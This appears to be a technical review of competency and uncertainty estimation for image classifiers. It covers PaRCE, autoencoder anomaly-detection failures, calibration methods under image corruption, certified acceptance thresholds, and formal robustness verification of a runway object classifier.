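An autoencoder is trained to copy its training images well, but ordinary training doesn't penalise it for copying other images well too. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder, which computes only weighted sums, can perfectly copy images that are arbitrarily far from every training image. If its latent code has d numbers, a fully trained linear autoencoder finds the d directions in which the training images vary most. Its copy of an image is the nearest point on the flat surface that these directions span. The surface extends without limit, and any image already on it has a loss of zero.

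Their simplest nonlinear example has two values per data point, which are equal in every training example. A small network can learn to store the shared value and output it twice. Even if all the training values were below 2, this network would copy the point (100, 100) perfectly. If the two values are pixels, this point is a much brighter version of a familiar image.

A real image network has many layers and is far from linear, so the proof doesn't apply directly to PaRCE. But Bouman and Heskes also trained small nonlinear autoencoders on two-dimensional data and mapped the regions where the loss was close to zero. They found similar failures there, and failures on real images as well. An autoencoder could reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well even when its latent code was small. Some earlier researchers had blamed such failures on networks that learn to pass any input through unchanged, but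 a small enough code can prevent that.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite ways for an autoencoder to fail, by copying unfamiliar images too well or by copying some ordinary images badly. Suppose each image consists of only two values, and images of one class vary only in the first value while images of the other vary only in the second. On a graph, the two classes lie along the two axes. A linear network that copies both classes perfectly must also copy every other point on the graph, including points that mix the two classes. If its code has room for only one number, it can't preserve both axes, and some ordinary images get a high loss. A nonlinear network could in principle preserve only the two axes, but the usual training loss doesn't push it to do so.

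Yamaç and colleagues illustrate the first failure with handwritten digits, treating 4, 5 and 7 as familiar and all other digits as anomalies. The autoencoder can't reconstruct an 8 well, so the 8 gets a large loss. A 1 can get a small loss, probably because its single stroke resembles parts of the familiar digits.

The same thing could easily happen with road signs. An overexposed 80 whose 8 looks partly like a 3 lies between the familiar 80 and 30 signs, so an autoencoder that can reconstruct both may also be able to reconstruct the mixture. The autoencoder has also seen both digits of the unfamiliar 20 sign, because the familiar limits run from 30 to 120, and every 120 sign contains a 2 and every sign contains a 0. A high loss on such images would be informative, but a low loss is weak evidence that they are in-distribution.

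One remedy is to train the autoencoder on damaged images as well. Yamaç and colleagues add a controlled disturbance to a clean image and train the network to reconstruct the clean original. They also penalize reconstructions that stay too close to the damaged input, and the required distance grows with the amount of damage. If this works, a damaged image differs from its reconstruction and gets a high loss. They report better detection of image degradations that were absent from training, although their mathematical guarantee covers only disturbances like those used in training.

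In a competency estimator, this remedy could also lower the scores of slightly noisy signs that the classifier still reads correctly.

### Tests on unfamiliar objects, classes and places

Pohland and Tomlin tested PaRCE on three datasets. The first is a set of lunar images from a simulation, in which the classifier distinguishes kinds of terrain such as smooth ground and the inside of a crater. The training images show an uninhabited moon, and the OOD images add astronauts and human-made structures. The second dataset is the speed-limit signs, with the 20 km/h sign held out. The third is a set of photographs from a park, where the training images show forest and grass and the OOD images come from around a pavilion.

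The table compares PaRCE with three simpler scores. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, which softens the probabilities. The k-nearest-neighbour score (k-NN) uses the distance between an image's features and those of the closest training images.

| | Lunar | Speed limits | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC, correct vs. OOD** | | | |
| PaRCE | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
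| MSP | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| k-NN | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| **AUROC, correct vs. incorrect** | | | |
| PaRCE | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| **PaRCE, seconds per image** | 0.027 | 0.093 | 0.023 |

The lunar result is the best evidence for the method. No score in the comparison other than PaRCE had an AUROC above 0.87 for separating correctly classified images from those with astronauts and structures. At a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD images, PaRCE wrongly flagged 8% of the correctly classified images, while k-NN flagged 37% and the MSP flagged all of them. An autoencoder is well suited to detecting large new objects in a plain landscape because they change many pixels and don't resemble anything in the training set.

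On the speed-limit signs, PaRCE did no better than the MSP. The AUROCs are the same to two decimal places in both comparisons, and the false positive rates are within 0.01 of each other. The autoencoder therefore contributed little or nothing to the AUROC of 0.94 for detecting 20 signs, which came mostly from the classifier's lower confidence on these signs. This would be expected if the autoencoder can assemble a 20 from digits it learned in training.

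In the park, PaRCE detected the unfamiliar area very well, but so did k-NN and the Mahalanobis distance, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.96. On familiar scenes, PaRCE separated correct from incorrect predictions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.58, which is close to guessing and below the MSP's 0.67. Since PaRCE is the MSP multiplied by the estimated ID probability, the second factor must have made the ranking worse, possibly because an autoencoder loses the fine detail in leaves and grass whether or not the classifier recognises the scene. Temperature scaling reached 0.87 on the same task, so replacing the raw MSP in PaRCE with a softened one might recover some of the loss, although the ID factor would still vary.

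A score that detects OOD images well doesn't necessarily measure competency well, because the classifier may still label those images correctly. For example, it may recognize smooth ground even with an astronaut standing on it. Pohland and Tomlin put all such images in one OOD group, whatever the classifier's answer, so a low score counts as a success even when the prediction is right. Jaeger and colleagues complained about this confusion between OOD images and wrong predictions.

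The published figures for distinguishing misclassified images from OOD images can't all be right. For PaRCE on the speed-limit signs, Pohland and Tomlin report a KS distance of 0.07 and an FPR of 0.19. That FPR means a threshold that catches 95% of one group also flags 19% of the other. The two cumulative distributions therefore differ by 0.76 at that threshold, so the KS distance must be at least 0.76. The lunar figures conflict in the same way, with a reported KS distance of 0.71 and an FPR that implies at least 0.86. Perhaps the FPR and AUROC were calculated using all the in-distribution images, not just the misclassified ones. If the KS distances are correct, PaRCE separates misclassified in-distribution images from OOD images well on the lunar and park datasets, but hardly at all on the speed-limit signs.

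PaRCE took between 0.02 and 0.1 seconds per image, which is fast enough for many uses. The MSP took about 0.0001 seconds, since the classifier has already computed it. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off, took between 0.2 and 6.8 seconds.

The comparison leaves out other detectors based on reconstruction. In the navigation paper, Pohland and Tomlin say they found these methods used too much memory. But a plain threshold on PaRCE's own reconstruction loss would have needed no extra network, and including it would have separated the autoencoder's contribution from that of the class statistics and softmax weights.

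## Calibrating the score on clean held-out images

PaRCE's formula has one free parameter, z, which all classes share. Pohland and Tomlin try values of z in steps of 0.05, compute the average score over the holdout images for each value, and keep the one whose average is closest to the classifier's accuracy on the same images. If the classifier labels 96% of them correctly, the average score should be near 0.96.

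### When a match exists

The limits of this procedure follow from the formula and are not results from the paper. As z increases, every ID factor rises from zero towards one, so the average score rises from zero towards the mean MSP but never exceeds it. The average score can match the accuracy on the holdout set exactly only if the mean MSP on that set is higher than the accuracy, so the classifier must be overconfident on average.

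Many classifiers are overconfident. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 1,000 held-out images. Its mean MSP was 0.981, but it labelled only 92.4% of the images correctly. Some newer networks are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in three recent designs on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2%, and its confidence was off by 9.4 percentage points on average. If its confidence was too low throughout, its mean MSP was about 0.77, and no value of z could raise PaRCE's average above that.

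When a match exists, the classifier's overconfidence determines how strict the ID factor is. With a mean MSP of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.96, the ID factor must average about 0.96/0.99 = 0.97. Suppose the losses are Gaussian, their ratio of mean to standard deviation is the same for every class, and every MSP is close to 0.99. If the ID factor falls to one half at a loss t standard deviations above the class mean, its average over ordinary images is Φ(t/√2). For several accuracies, the table shows the t that produces a match and the ID factor of an image whose loss is four standard deviations above the mean.

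| Accuracy (mean MSP 0.99) | Average ID factor needed | t | ID factor at four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.96 | 0.97 | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 3.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.989 | 0.999 | 4.4 | 0.64 |

The same unusual image can get an ID factor of almost zero or of 0.64, depending only on how overconfident the classifier is on clean images. This link is unjustified, because a classifier's overconfidence on clean road signs has little to do with how unusual a badly reconstructed sign is.

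The last row also shows that if the overconfidence is corrected first, the ID factor has almost no effect on clean data. Once the mean MSP equals the accuracy, the ID factor would have to be 1 for every holdout image, so the average keeps improving as z grows and the search returns the largest value it tries. If the search stopped at t = 6, an image whose loss is four standard deviations above the mean would keep an ID factor of 0.98. The factor would still fall for much larger losses, but where it starts to fall would depend on where the search stopped.

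The step size of 0.05 matters much less. At an accuracy of 0.96, one step changes the average score by about 0.002, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.006 in the accuracy measured on 1,000 holdout images.

### What a matching average leaves open

An average score that matches the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that the score is useful. If the accuracy is 96%, a function that gives every image 0.96 matches it exactly but can't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The average can match even when the score ranks images backwards. Suppose half the images score 0.92 and are all classified correctly, while the other half score 1.00 and are classified with 92% accuracy. The average score and the accuracy are then both 0.96.

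Matching the average also means the score can no longer be read as a lower bound on competency, which is how Pohland and Tomlin describe it. If no score exceeded the actual competency, the average score could equal the accuracy only if every score were exactly right. In practice, a score that matches on average is therefore too high for some images and too low for others. The gap between the ID factor and 1 loses its original meaning too. In the example with an average of 0.97, every holdout image is in-distribution, and the missing 3% offsets the classifier's overconfidence. This reduction falls mostly on images with a high reconstruction loss, which aren't necessarily the ones the classifier gets wrong.

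A stricter test sorts the images into bins by score and compares the average score with the accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy in bin b − average score in bin b |

Suppose 60 of 100 images score 0.95 and 54 of them are correct, while the other 40 score 0.45 and 21 of them are correct. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.75, so this score would pass PaRCE's test. But the accuracy is 0.90 in the high-scoring bin and 0.525 in the low-scoring bin, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.06.

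A constant score of 0.75 would have an ECE of zero on these images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier that always outputs the overall class frequencies is likewise perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The uneven score has a Brier score of 0.158, and the constant score has one of 0.188.

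The ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn, and it is unreliable for small samples, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). Chance alone makes it positive, even for a perfectly calibrated score. If a score of 0.9 is exactly right, a bin of 100 images with that score will still have an average gap of about 0.024 between score and accuracy.

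To test ALICE, Rajendran and LeVine trained a ResNet32 network, sorted its ALICE scores into ten bins, and plotted each bin's share of competent predictions, gap from perfect calibration and number of images. They repeated this at several stages of training and with several error functions, using a tolerance of 0.2 for cross-entropy. They judged ALICE "relatively well-calibrated" throughout. This test is harder than matching an average, and ALICE passed it without a parameter fitted for the purpose. However, the test used only clean images, and the paper reports no ECE. Its text also names CIFAR-100 as the dataset, while the caption names CIFAR-10.

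The result suggests that their program doesn't take its reference distances from a single class, because doing so would have put an accurate classifier's scores far below its accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

The usual way to calibrate the MSP itself is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

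p(class k) = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

Here z_k is a logit, not PaRCE's z. One chooses T to minimise the average negative log probability of the true label over the holdout set. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the MSP of the overexposed sign falls from 0.978 to 0.78. The predicted label stays the same for any T, because dividing the logits by T doesn't change their order.

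This single number works well on clean images. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it lowered the ECE of a CIFAR-10 network from 4.16% to 1.14%. For the underconfident ConvNeXt, Hekler and colleagues measured a drop from 0.094 to 0.016, presumably with a temperature below 1.

The temperature T corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the images used to fit it, but the gap can differ on other kinds of images. For example, if a two-class classifier's top logit typically leads by 4 on clean images, its MSP is typically 0.98. If its accuracy on those images is 0.95, a temperature of 1.36 lowers the MSP to match. If noise then reduces the typical lead only slightly, to 3.5, but lowers accuracy to 0.60, the same temperature gives an MSP of 0.93. The noisy images would need a temperature of 8.6, which could not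 have been determined from the clean held-out images.

### Calibration under corruption

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed this problem on a large scale by applying 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With temperature scaling, the ECE was low for weak corruptions but rose significantly as they got stronger. Temperature scaling still did better than the plain MSP. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, performed best under corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

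Recent measurements agree that clean calibration doesn't last, but they disagree about whether temperature scaling is better than nothing:

- On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, according to *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), the error rose with severity for every method. Temperature scaling often still beat the uncalibrated network, but it deteriorated badly under severe corruption, especially noise.
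- On satellite images with synthetic clouds, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found practically no effect. The average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones.
- On ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) found that it frequently made calibration worse. The cases include brightness changes, pixelation and two kinds of noise.

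An explanation from Hekler and colleagues may account for much of this. Corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. An overconfident classifier gets a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence and so helps at least a little on corrupted images too. An underconfident classifier's ECE at first falls as the corruption gets stronger, because the relative rise in confidence offsets its underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence beforehand, so corruption makes the classifier overconfident sooner. For EVA, another of the recent networks, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of ImageNet-C's five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with the unscaled network.

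Without this calibration, some newer networks still become overconfident or underconfident on corrupted images. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports that the ECE of a single pretrained ViT-B/16 rose from 4% to 10% on ImageNet-C, while an ensemble's stayed at about 1–2%.

PaRCE may have an advantage over temperature scaling, which applies the same correction to every image, because PaRCE's ID factor can fall when a corrupted image has a high reconstruction loss. But the fit to clean images gives no evidence of how far the factor should fall.

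### Calibrating on damaged images

One remedy is to damage the held-out images before fitting the calibration. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) add Gaussian noise to copies of these images at ten strengths, chosen so that the classifier's accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal level to chance. They then fit the calibration to all the copies together.

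They tried this with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed accuracy. The test images had other kinds of damage, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10 and blur, fog or pixelation for ImageNet. The table gives the average ECE for four of their eleven networks.

| | No calibration | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, clean images | Isotonic, noisy images |
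|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

The noisy fit improved isotonic regression for all eleven networks. It improved temperature scaling for nine, but doubled the error for VGG19 on ImageNet, so the paper's claim that the method beat standard calibration for every architecture is a little too strong.

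Fitting to noisy images worsens calibration on clean ones, at least for temperature scaling. On clean ImageNet photographs, a temperature fitted to noisy images did about as badly as no calibration. Tomani and colleagues suspect that a single temperature can't suit every level of damage. They found no comparable loss on clean images with isotonic regression, which can lower middling scores while leaving the highest ones unchanged. It can correct the scores of noisy images without such a loss only if those scores tend to be lower to begin with, because a noisy image with an MSP of 0.99 gets the same calibrated score as a clean one with the same MSP.

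One could fit PaRCE's z to damaged images in the same way. This would often solve the problem of underconfident classifiers, because a match exists whenever the average MSP over the whole mixture exceeds the accuracy. But it could also make the scores of clean images far too low. Suppose the mixture has a mean MSP of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.55, so the ID factor has to average 0.61. In the worst case, the noise leaves the reconstruction losses unchanged, and clean images get the same average ID factor. Their average score would then be about 0.60, although the classifier labels 96% of them correctly. The fit can work only if damage raises the loss. It also assumes how common each level of damage is, since a different mixture would produce a different z.

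Later work has looked for corrections that don't require guessing how images will be damaged. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or location. They note that random perturbations help only as far as they resemble the shifts that occur. They also tested density-aware calibration, which gives each image its own temperature based on how far its features lie from those of known images. The idea is similar to ALICE's ID factor. The method helped considerably on mammograms, but it made some calibrators worse on tissue slides and did little on many of the other tasks.

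Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most reliable method for a single network was to add photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the classes, to the calibration images. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well under shift as a more elaborate method designed for shift, even when the task was reading X-rays. The textures probably work by raising the temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. That would also explain why calibration often got worse on ordinary images. For ensembles, the extra images often did harm, and calibrating each network separately on ordinary images worked better.

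### From a score to a certified threshold

A system that accepts or rejects predictions needs a threshold rather than a probability. One can choose the threshold from labelled holdout images, with a statistical guarantee on the error rate among accepted predictions. The score then doesn't have to be calibrated, because only the order of the scores matters.

Suppose a threshold accepts m holdout images and the classifier mislabels k of them. The observed error rate k/m might be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound on the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors among m images would have only a small, preset probability. A threshold is certified if its bound is below the target, and the system uses the certified threshold that accepts the most images. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the preset probability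 has to shrink as the number of tests grows.

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard applies this to its CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with 92.9% test accuracy. The scores include the MSP, the entropy of the softmax probabilities (which is higher when they are more spread out), and the distance between an image's features and the centre of the predicted class. Another combines these three in a logistic regression. There were 315 rules, from 21 candidate thresholds for each combination of five scores and three holdout sizes. To have 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, Gogulapati divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by 315, which leaves 0.016% per rule.

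The table shows the share of 10,000 test images that each score accepted with a target error rate of 5%.

| Score | 250 holdout images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | Not certified | Not certified | 62.0% |
| All three combined | Not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

With 250 images, neither distance-based score had a threshold that could be certified, so both rejected every image. At 0.016% per rule, the bound requires at least 171 accepted images with no errors to certify a 5% error rate, or 220 with one error. With two errors, 250 images are not enough.

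This calculation, which is not in the paper, also makes the success of MSP and entropy look less secure. Among the 70% of test images with the lowest entropy, the classifier mislabeled 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in about 175 accepted images is only about one in three, so another draw of 250 images might well have certified nothing for entropy either. For distance, the error rate was 2.2%, and the chance of seeing no errors was about 2%.

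With 1,000 holdout images, the bounds were very conservative. The MSP threshold accepted 845 of them with 15 errors, an error rate of 1.8%, but the bound on that rate was 4.0%. On the test images, the error rate was 2.1%, well below the 5% target. A smaller set of candidate thresholds would make the bounds less conservative.

Distance did badly because it ranked errors less well than the MSP, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.92. Adding it to the MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88, but improved calibration, reducing the ECE from 0.026 to 0.019. The experiment is only weak evidence against ALICE because it used one dataset and one training run, and its distance ignores the correlations that ALICE's Mahalanobis distance takes into account.

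The guarantee holds for future images from the same source as the holdout images. ShiftGuard includes no tests on shifted or corrupted data, and Gogulapati makes no claim about them. An overexposed 80 sign classified as "30" with an MSP of 0.98 could pass a threshold certified on clean signs, and a large share of the overexposed signs that pass could be misclassified without contradicting the certificate. One could instead certify a threshold on labelled overexposed signs, but the guarantee would then cover only signs with that mixture of exposures.

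## What brightness, contrast, noise and pixelation changes do to an image

Pohland and Tomlin made their brightened signs and other altered images on a computer, changing one property of a clean test photograph at a time. Their PaRCE paper lists the settings but gives no formulas. The definitions below are the usual ones and fit those settings, but confirming that Pohland and Tomlin used them would require checking the PaRCE code.

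### The formulas

A digital image normally stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). A colour pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue. Here, x is a value before a change and x′ is the value after it.

| Change | New value | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x′ = b·x | b is the brightness factor |
| Contrast | x′ = m + c·(x − m) | c is the contrast factor and m the average brightness of the whole image |
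| Saturation | x′ = g + s·(x − g) | s is the saturation factor and g the pixel's grey value, a weighted average of its red, green and blue |
| Noise | x′ = x + u | u is a random number between −a and a, different for every value |
| Pixelation | x′ = average of x over a block | each block is a square with sides of p pixels |

The program then rounds x′ to a whole number and clips it, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255.

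A factor of 1 leaves brightness, contrast and saturation unchanged. Pillow, a common Python image library, follows the same convention and puts no limit on the factor, according to the copy of its source code on GeneNetwork. According to NRTK's *Implementations*, that robustness-testing toolkit also uses Pillow to change brightness and contrast.

Suppose an image consists of three grey pixels with values of 60, 120 and 200, so the average is about 127.

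| Change | 60 | 120 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 3 | 180 | 255 | 255 |
| Brightness × 0.25 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Contrast × 0.25 | 110 | 125 | 145 |
| Contrast × 3 | 0 | 107 | 255 |
| Pixelation with all three in one block | 127 | 127 | 127 |

Multiplying the brightness by 3 turns every pixel value of 85 or more into 255, so values such as 120 and 200 become identical and no later step can recover the difference. At a factor of 5, every value of 51 or more becomes 255. The overexposed 80 sign could lose the left-hand strokes of its 8 this way if glare had already raised them to a grey of 90 against a background of 200.

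Multiplying by 0.25 keeps the three values distinct, and multiplying by 4 restores them. Rounding usually loses a little information, because 256 possible values shrink to 65, and 119, 120 and 121 all become 30. But nearly all the information remains, so when a classifier fails on a dimmed sign, the main cause is probably that it never learned to classify dark images.

Lowering the contrast to 0.25 moves each pixel value three quarters of the way to the average. The gap between the darkest and lightest pixels shrinks from 140 to 35, and the change is also reversible apart from rounding. Raising the contrast can destroy detail in both the shadows and the highlights.

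Saturation works like contrast, except that each pixel moves away from its own grey value. A factor of 0 removes all colour. A large factor exaggerates barely visible tints. At a factor of 25, a nearly grey pixel with red, green and blue values of 130, 125 and 120 becomes a strong orange with values of 228, 103 and 0.

### Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression

*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025), a follow-up to PaRCE, describes its noise as uniform, meaning that every value in the range is equally likely. Uniform noise between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3. If the noise setting is a, settings of 20 and 120 give standard deviations of about 12 and 69. If the setting is the full width of the range, the standard deviations are half as large.

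Strong noise also reduces contrast because of clipping. With a = 120, a pixel of 60 becomes 0 a quarter of the time and its average rises to 67.5, while the average for a pixel of 200 falls to 191. Noise obscures small shapes more than large ones. Averaging over 25 neighbouring pixels cuts a standard deviation of 69 to about 14, but a thin stroke of a digit may contain fewer than 25 pixels.

Pixelation replaces each block of pixels with its average, which removes detail inside the block but keeps differences between blocks. A stroke much narrower than a block blends into the background, so two digits that differ only in such strokes can end up looking the same. An image labeled "80" may then fit "30" equally well. Pixelation can therefore add data uncertainty as well as make the image look unfamiliar.

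The follow-up paper describes "compressing the image to create pixelation", which presumably means shrinking the image and enlarging it again. This differs from JPEG compression, which also works on blocks, usually of 8 by 8 pixels, but represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat grey to a fine chequerboard. JPEG then rounds the weight of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. A strong edge inside a block usually survives, with faint ripples beside it, while weak texture disappears. Pixelation keeps only the flat pattern, so a classifier's accuracy on pixelated signs is a poor guide to its accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG files.

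### The settings in the PaRCE tests

Pohland and Tomlin started with seven properties: the five above plus blur and sharpness. They tried 21 settings of each on all three datasets and plotted the classifier's accuracy. Blur and sharpness often made little difference to accuracy, so they dropped both. For the other five, they used the plots to choose six settings per dataset. (The main text gives the impression that all 21 settings went into the comparison, but the appendix lists six.)

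| | Lunar | Speed limits | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor | 0.5 to 3 | 0.25 to 5 | 0.25 to 3 |
| Contrast factor | 0.25 to 4 | 0.25 to 5 | 0.25 to 2 |
| Saturation factor | 0 to 25 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 10 |
| Noise | 20 to 120 | 20 to 120 | 20 to 120 |
| Pixelation | 10 to 40 | 4 to 24 | 10 to 40 |

The saturation factors are probably highest for the lunar images because grey soil has little colour to exaggerate. On each dataset, two of the six brightness settings darken the image and four brighten it.

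The test left out blur, which would have shown whether an estimator raises false alarms about harmless changes. If the classifier still labels blurred images correctly, a good competency score should stay high on them.

The six settings for each of the five properties give 30 altered versions of each test set. Pohland and Tomlin sorted these versions by the classifier's accuracy into high (0.9 to 1.0), medium (0.5 to 0.9) and low (below 0.5) groups. Each group can include several kinds of alteration, and the same photograph can appear in all three. Because accuracy is measured over all the images at a setting, they all go in the same group. If the classifier is right 45% of the time at a noise setting of 80, every image at that setting is in the low group, including the 45% that it labels correctly.

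The proportions in these groups also depend on the settings chosen, so they don't indicate how often a rover on the moon or a car on a German road would encounter such images.

### How a change reaches the score

The same change can raise one part of a competency score and lower another. The calculations here follow from the formulas and are not results from the papers.

Dimming is the most troublesome case for PaRCE. Suppose the brightness falls to a quarter and the autoencoder's copy dims in proportion. Each pixel error is then a quarter as large, and the squared error is a sixteenth as large. A usual loss of 0.010 falls to about 0.0006, far below the class average, so the ID factor rises and the dark image scores as more familiar than the original. Lowering the contrast has the same effect if the copy matches the image's average brightness and loses contrast in proportion. Brightening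 by a factor of 3 would multiply the loss by nine, ignoring clipping.

A network made only of weighted sums and ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) would dim the copy in exact proportion to the image. Real networks also add learned constants, which don't shrink when the image gets darker. These constants might pull the copy of a dark image back towards the brightness of the training images, which would raise the loss.

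Dimming can lower an image's pixel values from around 0.5 to about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the image's usual loss is 0.010, the loss returns to that level when the reconstructed copy is too bright by only about 0.1, or a quarter of the lost brightness. If the copy is brighter still, the dark image looks less familiar than the original.

The follow-up paper offers some indirect evidence on this. Pohland and Tomlin collected images whose low scores had known causes and examined the autoencoder's copies of them. In the copies of overexposed images, the brightness was often closer to normal than in the originals, which counts against exact proportionality for bright images. But the collection included only low-scoring images, so it would have excluded any dark image with a faithful copy and a high score. The paper describes its brightness examples as overexposed, even though the method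 also allowed for darkening. This only weakly supports the idea that dark images seldom score low, because the paper doesn't give separate counts for dark and bright images. Plotting the reconstruction loss against the brightness factor would be an easy and direct test.

The whole score may fall even if the ID factor rises, because the classifier's own confidence can drop. In a classifier without added constants, dimming an image to a quarter of its brightness divides the logits by four, as a temperature of 4 would. The MSP of 0.978 in the earlier example with seven speed limits would fall to 0.45, but the label would stay the same. PaRCE's score could then be no higher than 0.45 on an image that the classifier still classifies correctly.

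ALICE could score the same image as very unusual, while PaRCE's autoencoder might reconstruct it with less error than the original. In a network without constants, the features also shrink to a quarter, so an image at a class centre 20 units of Mahalanobis distance from zero would move 15 units away from that centre. Rescaling every feature vector to length one, the remedy described earlier for varying feature lengths, would cancel this shift.

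The effect of noise is easier to predict. An autoencoder with a short code can't store random values for every pixel, so its reconstruction omits most of the noise, and the loss rises by roughly the variance of the noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, uniform noise adds about 0.002 to the loss at the weakest setting (a = 20) and about 0.07 at the strongest (a = 120), before clipping. For a class with a mean loss of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002, those increases are about 1 and 37 standard deviations. PaRCE should therefore detect strong noise easily, but it may also give low scores to moderately noisy images that the classifier still labels correctly.

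Pixelation can raise or lower the loss. Autoencoder copies tend to be blurry, so much of the usual loss comes from fine detail, which pixelation removes. But pixelation also adds sharp edges between blocks, which the training images didn't have. In the follow-up paper, the copies often smoothed these blocks away, which adds to the loss, though again only among images with low scores.

### Worst-case noise on a runway

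A classifier can be more sensitive to one kind of change than another. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, studied this with formal verification, which tries to prove that no change within given limits can alter the label. Their classifier, an Airbus prototype, sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. They tried to verify the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that it labelled correctly.

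Their definitions differ from the ones above. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change rescales each pixel's difference from a fixed value of 0.2585. Noise means any combination of pixel changes in which no value changes by more than a set limit, so the verifier searches for the worst combination.

| Largest change allowed | Images with a proof that the label can't change |
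|---|---|
| Brightness ± 0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 |
| Brightness ± 0.5 | 958 of 1,097 |
| Contrast factor 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 of 1,145 |
| Contrast factor 0.1 to 1.9 | 241 of 1,145 |
| Noise ± 0.05 | 235 of 1,097 |
| Noise ± 0.1 | 14 of 1,097 |

The brightness and noise rows exclude 48 images whose analysis timed out. At a noise limit of 0.05, the verifier found a change that altered the label for 325 images and was inconclusive for the other 537. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring because engineers can partly reduce camera noise but can't predict every lighting condition.

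The comparison is uneven, however, because a noise limit of 0.05 also allows adding 0.05 to every pixel, so worst-case noise can never be safer than a brightness change at the same limit. Worst-case noise is also much more harmful than random noise. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,024 pixels, each weighted +1 or −1. If each pixel moves by at most 1 unit, worst-case noise can shift the score by 1,024, whereas uniform random noise typically shifts it by about 18. A brightness change doesn't shift it at all if the plus and minus weights balance. The result is useful evidence about deliberate attacks, but it doesn't show that the random noise in the PaRCE tests does more damage than brightness changes.

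The brightness formula also doesn't clip pixel values, so a pixel of 0.8 can become 1.3 and no difference between pixels is lost. The proofs therefore don't cover overexposure, in which a camera loses those differences.

Elboher and colleagues also combined noise with brightness changes, which they consider more realistic. With noise limited to 0.05, adding brightness changes of up to 0.5 reduced the number of images proven robust from 235 to 52. They couldn't combine noise with contrast in the same way, because contrast multiplies the pixel values and verifiers generally handle only sums.

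### How much change a person tolerates

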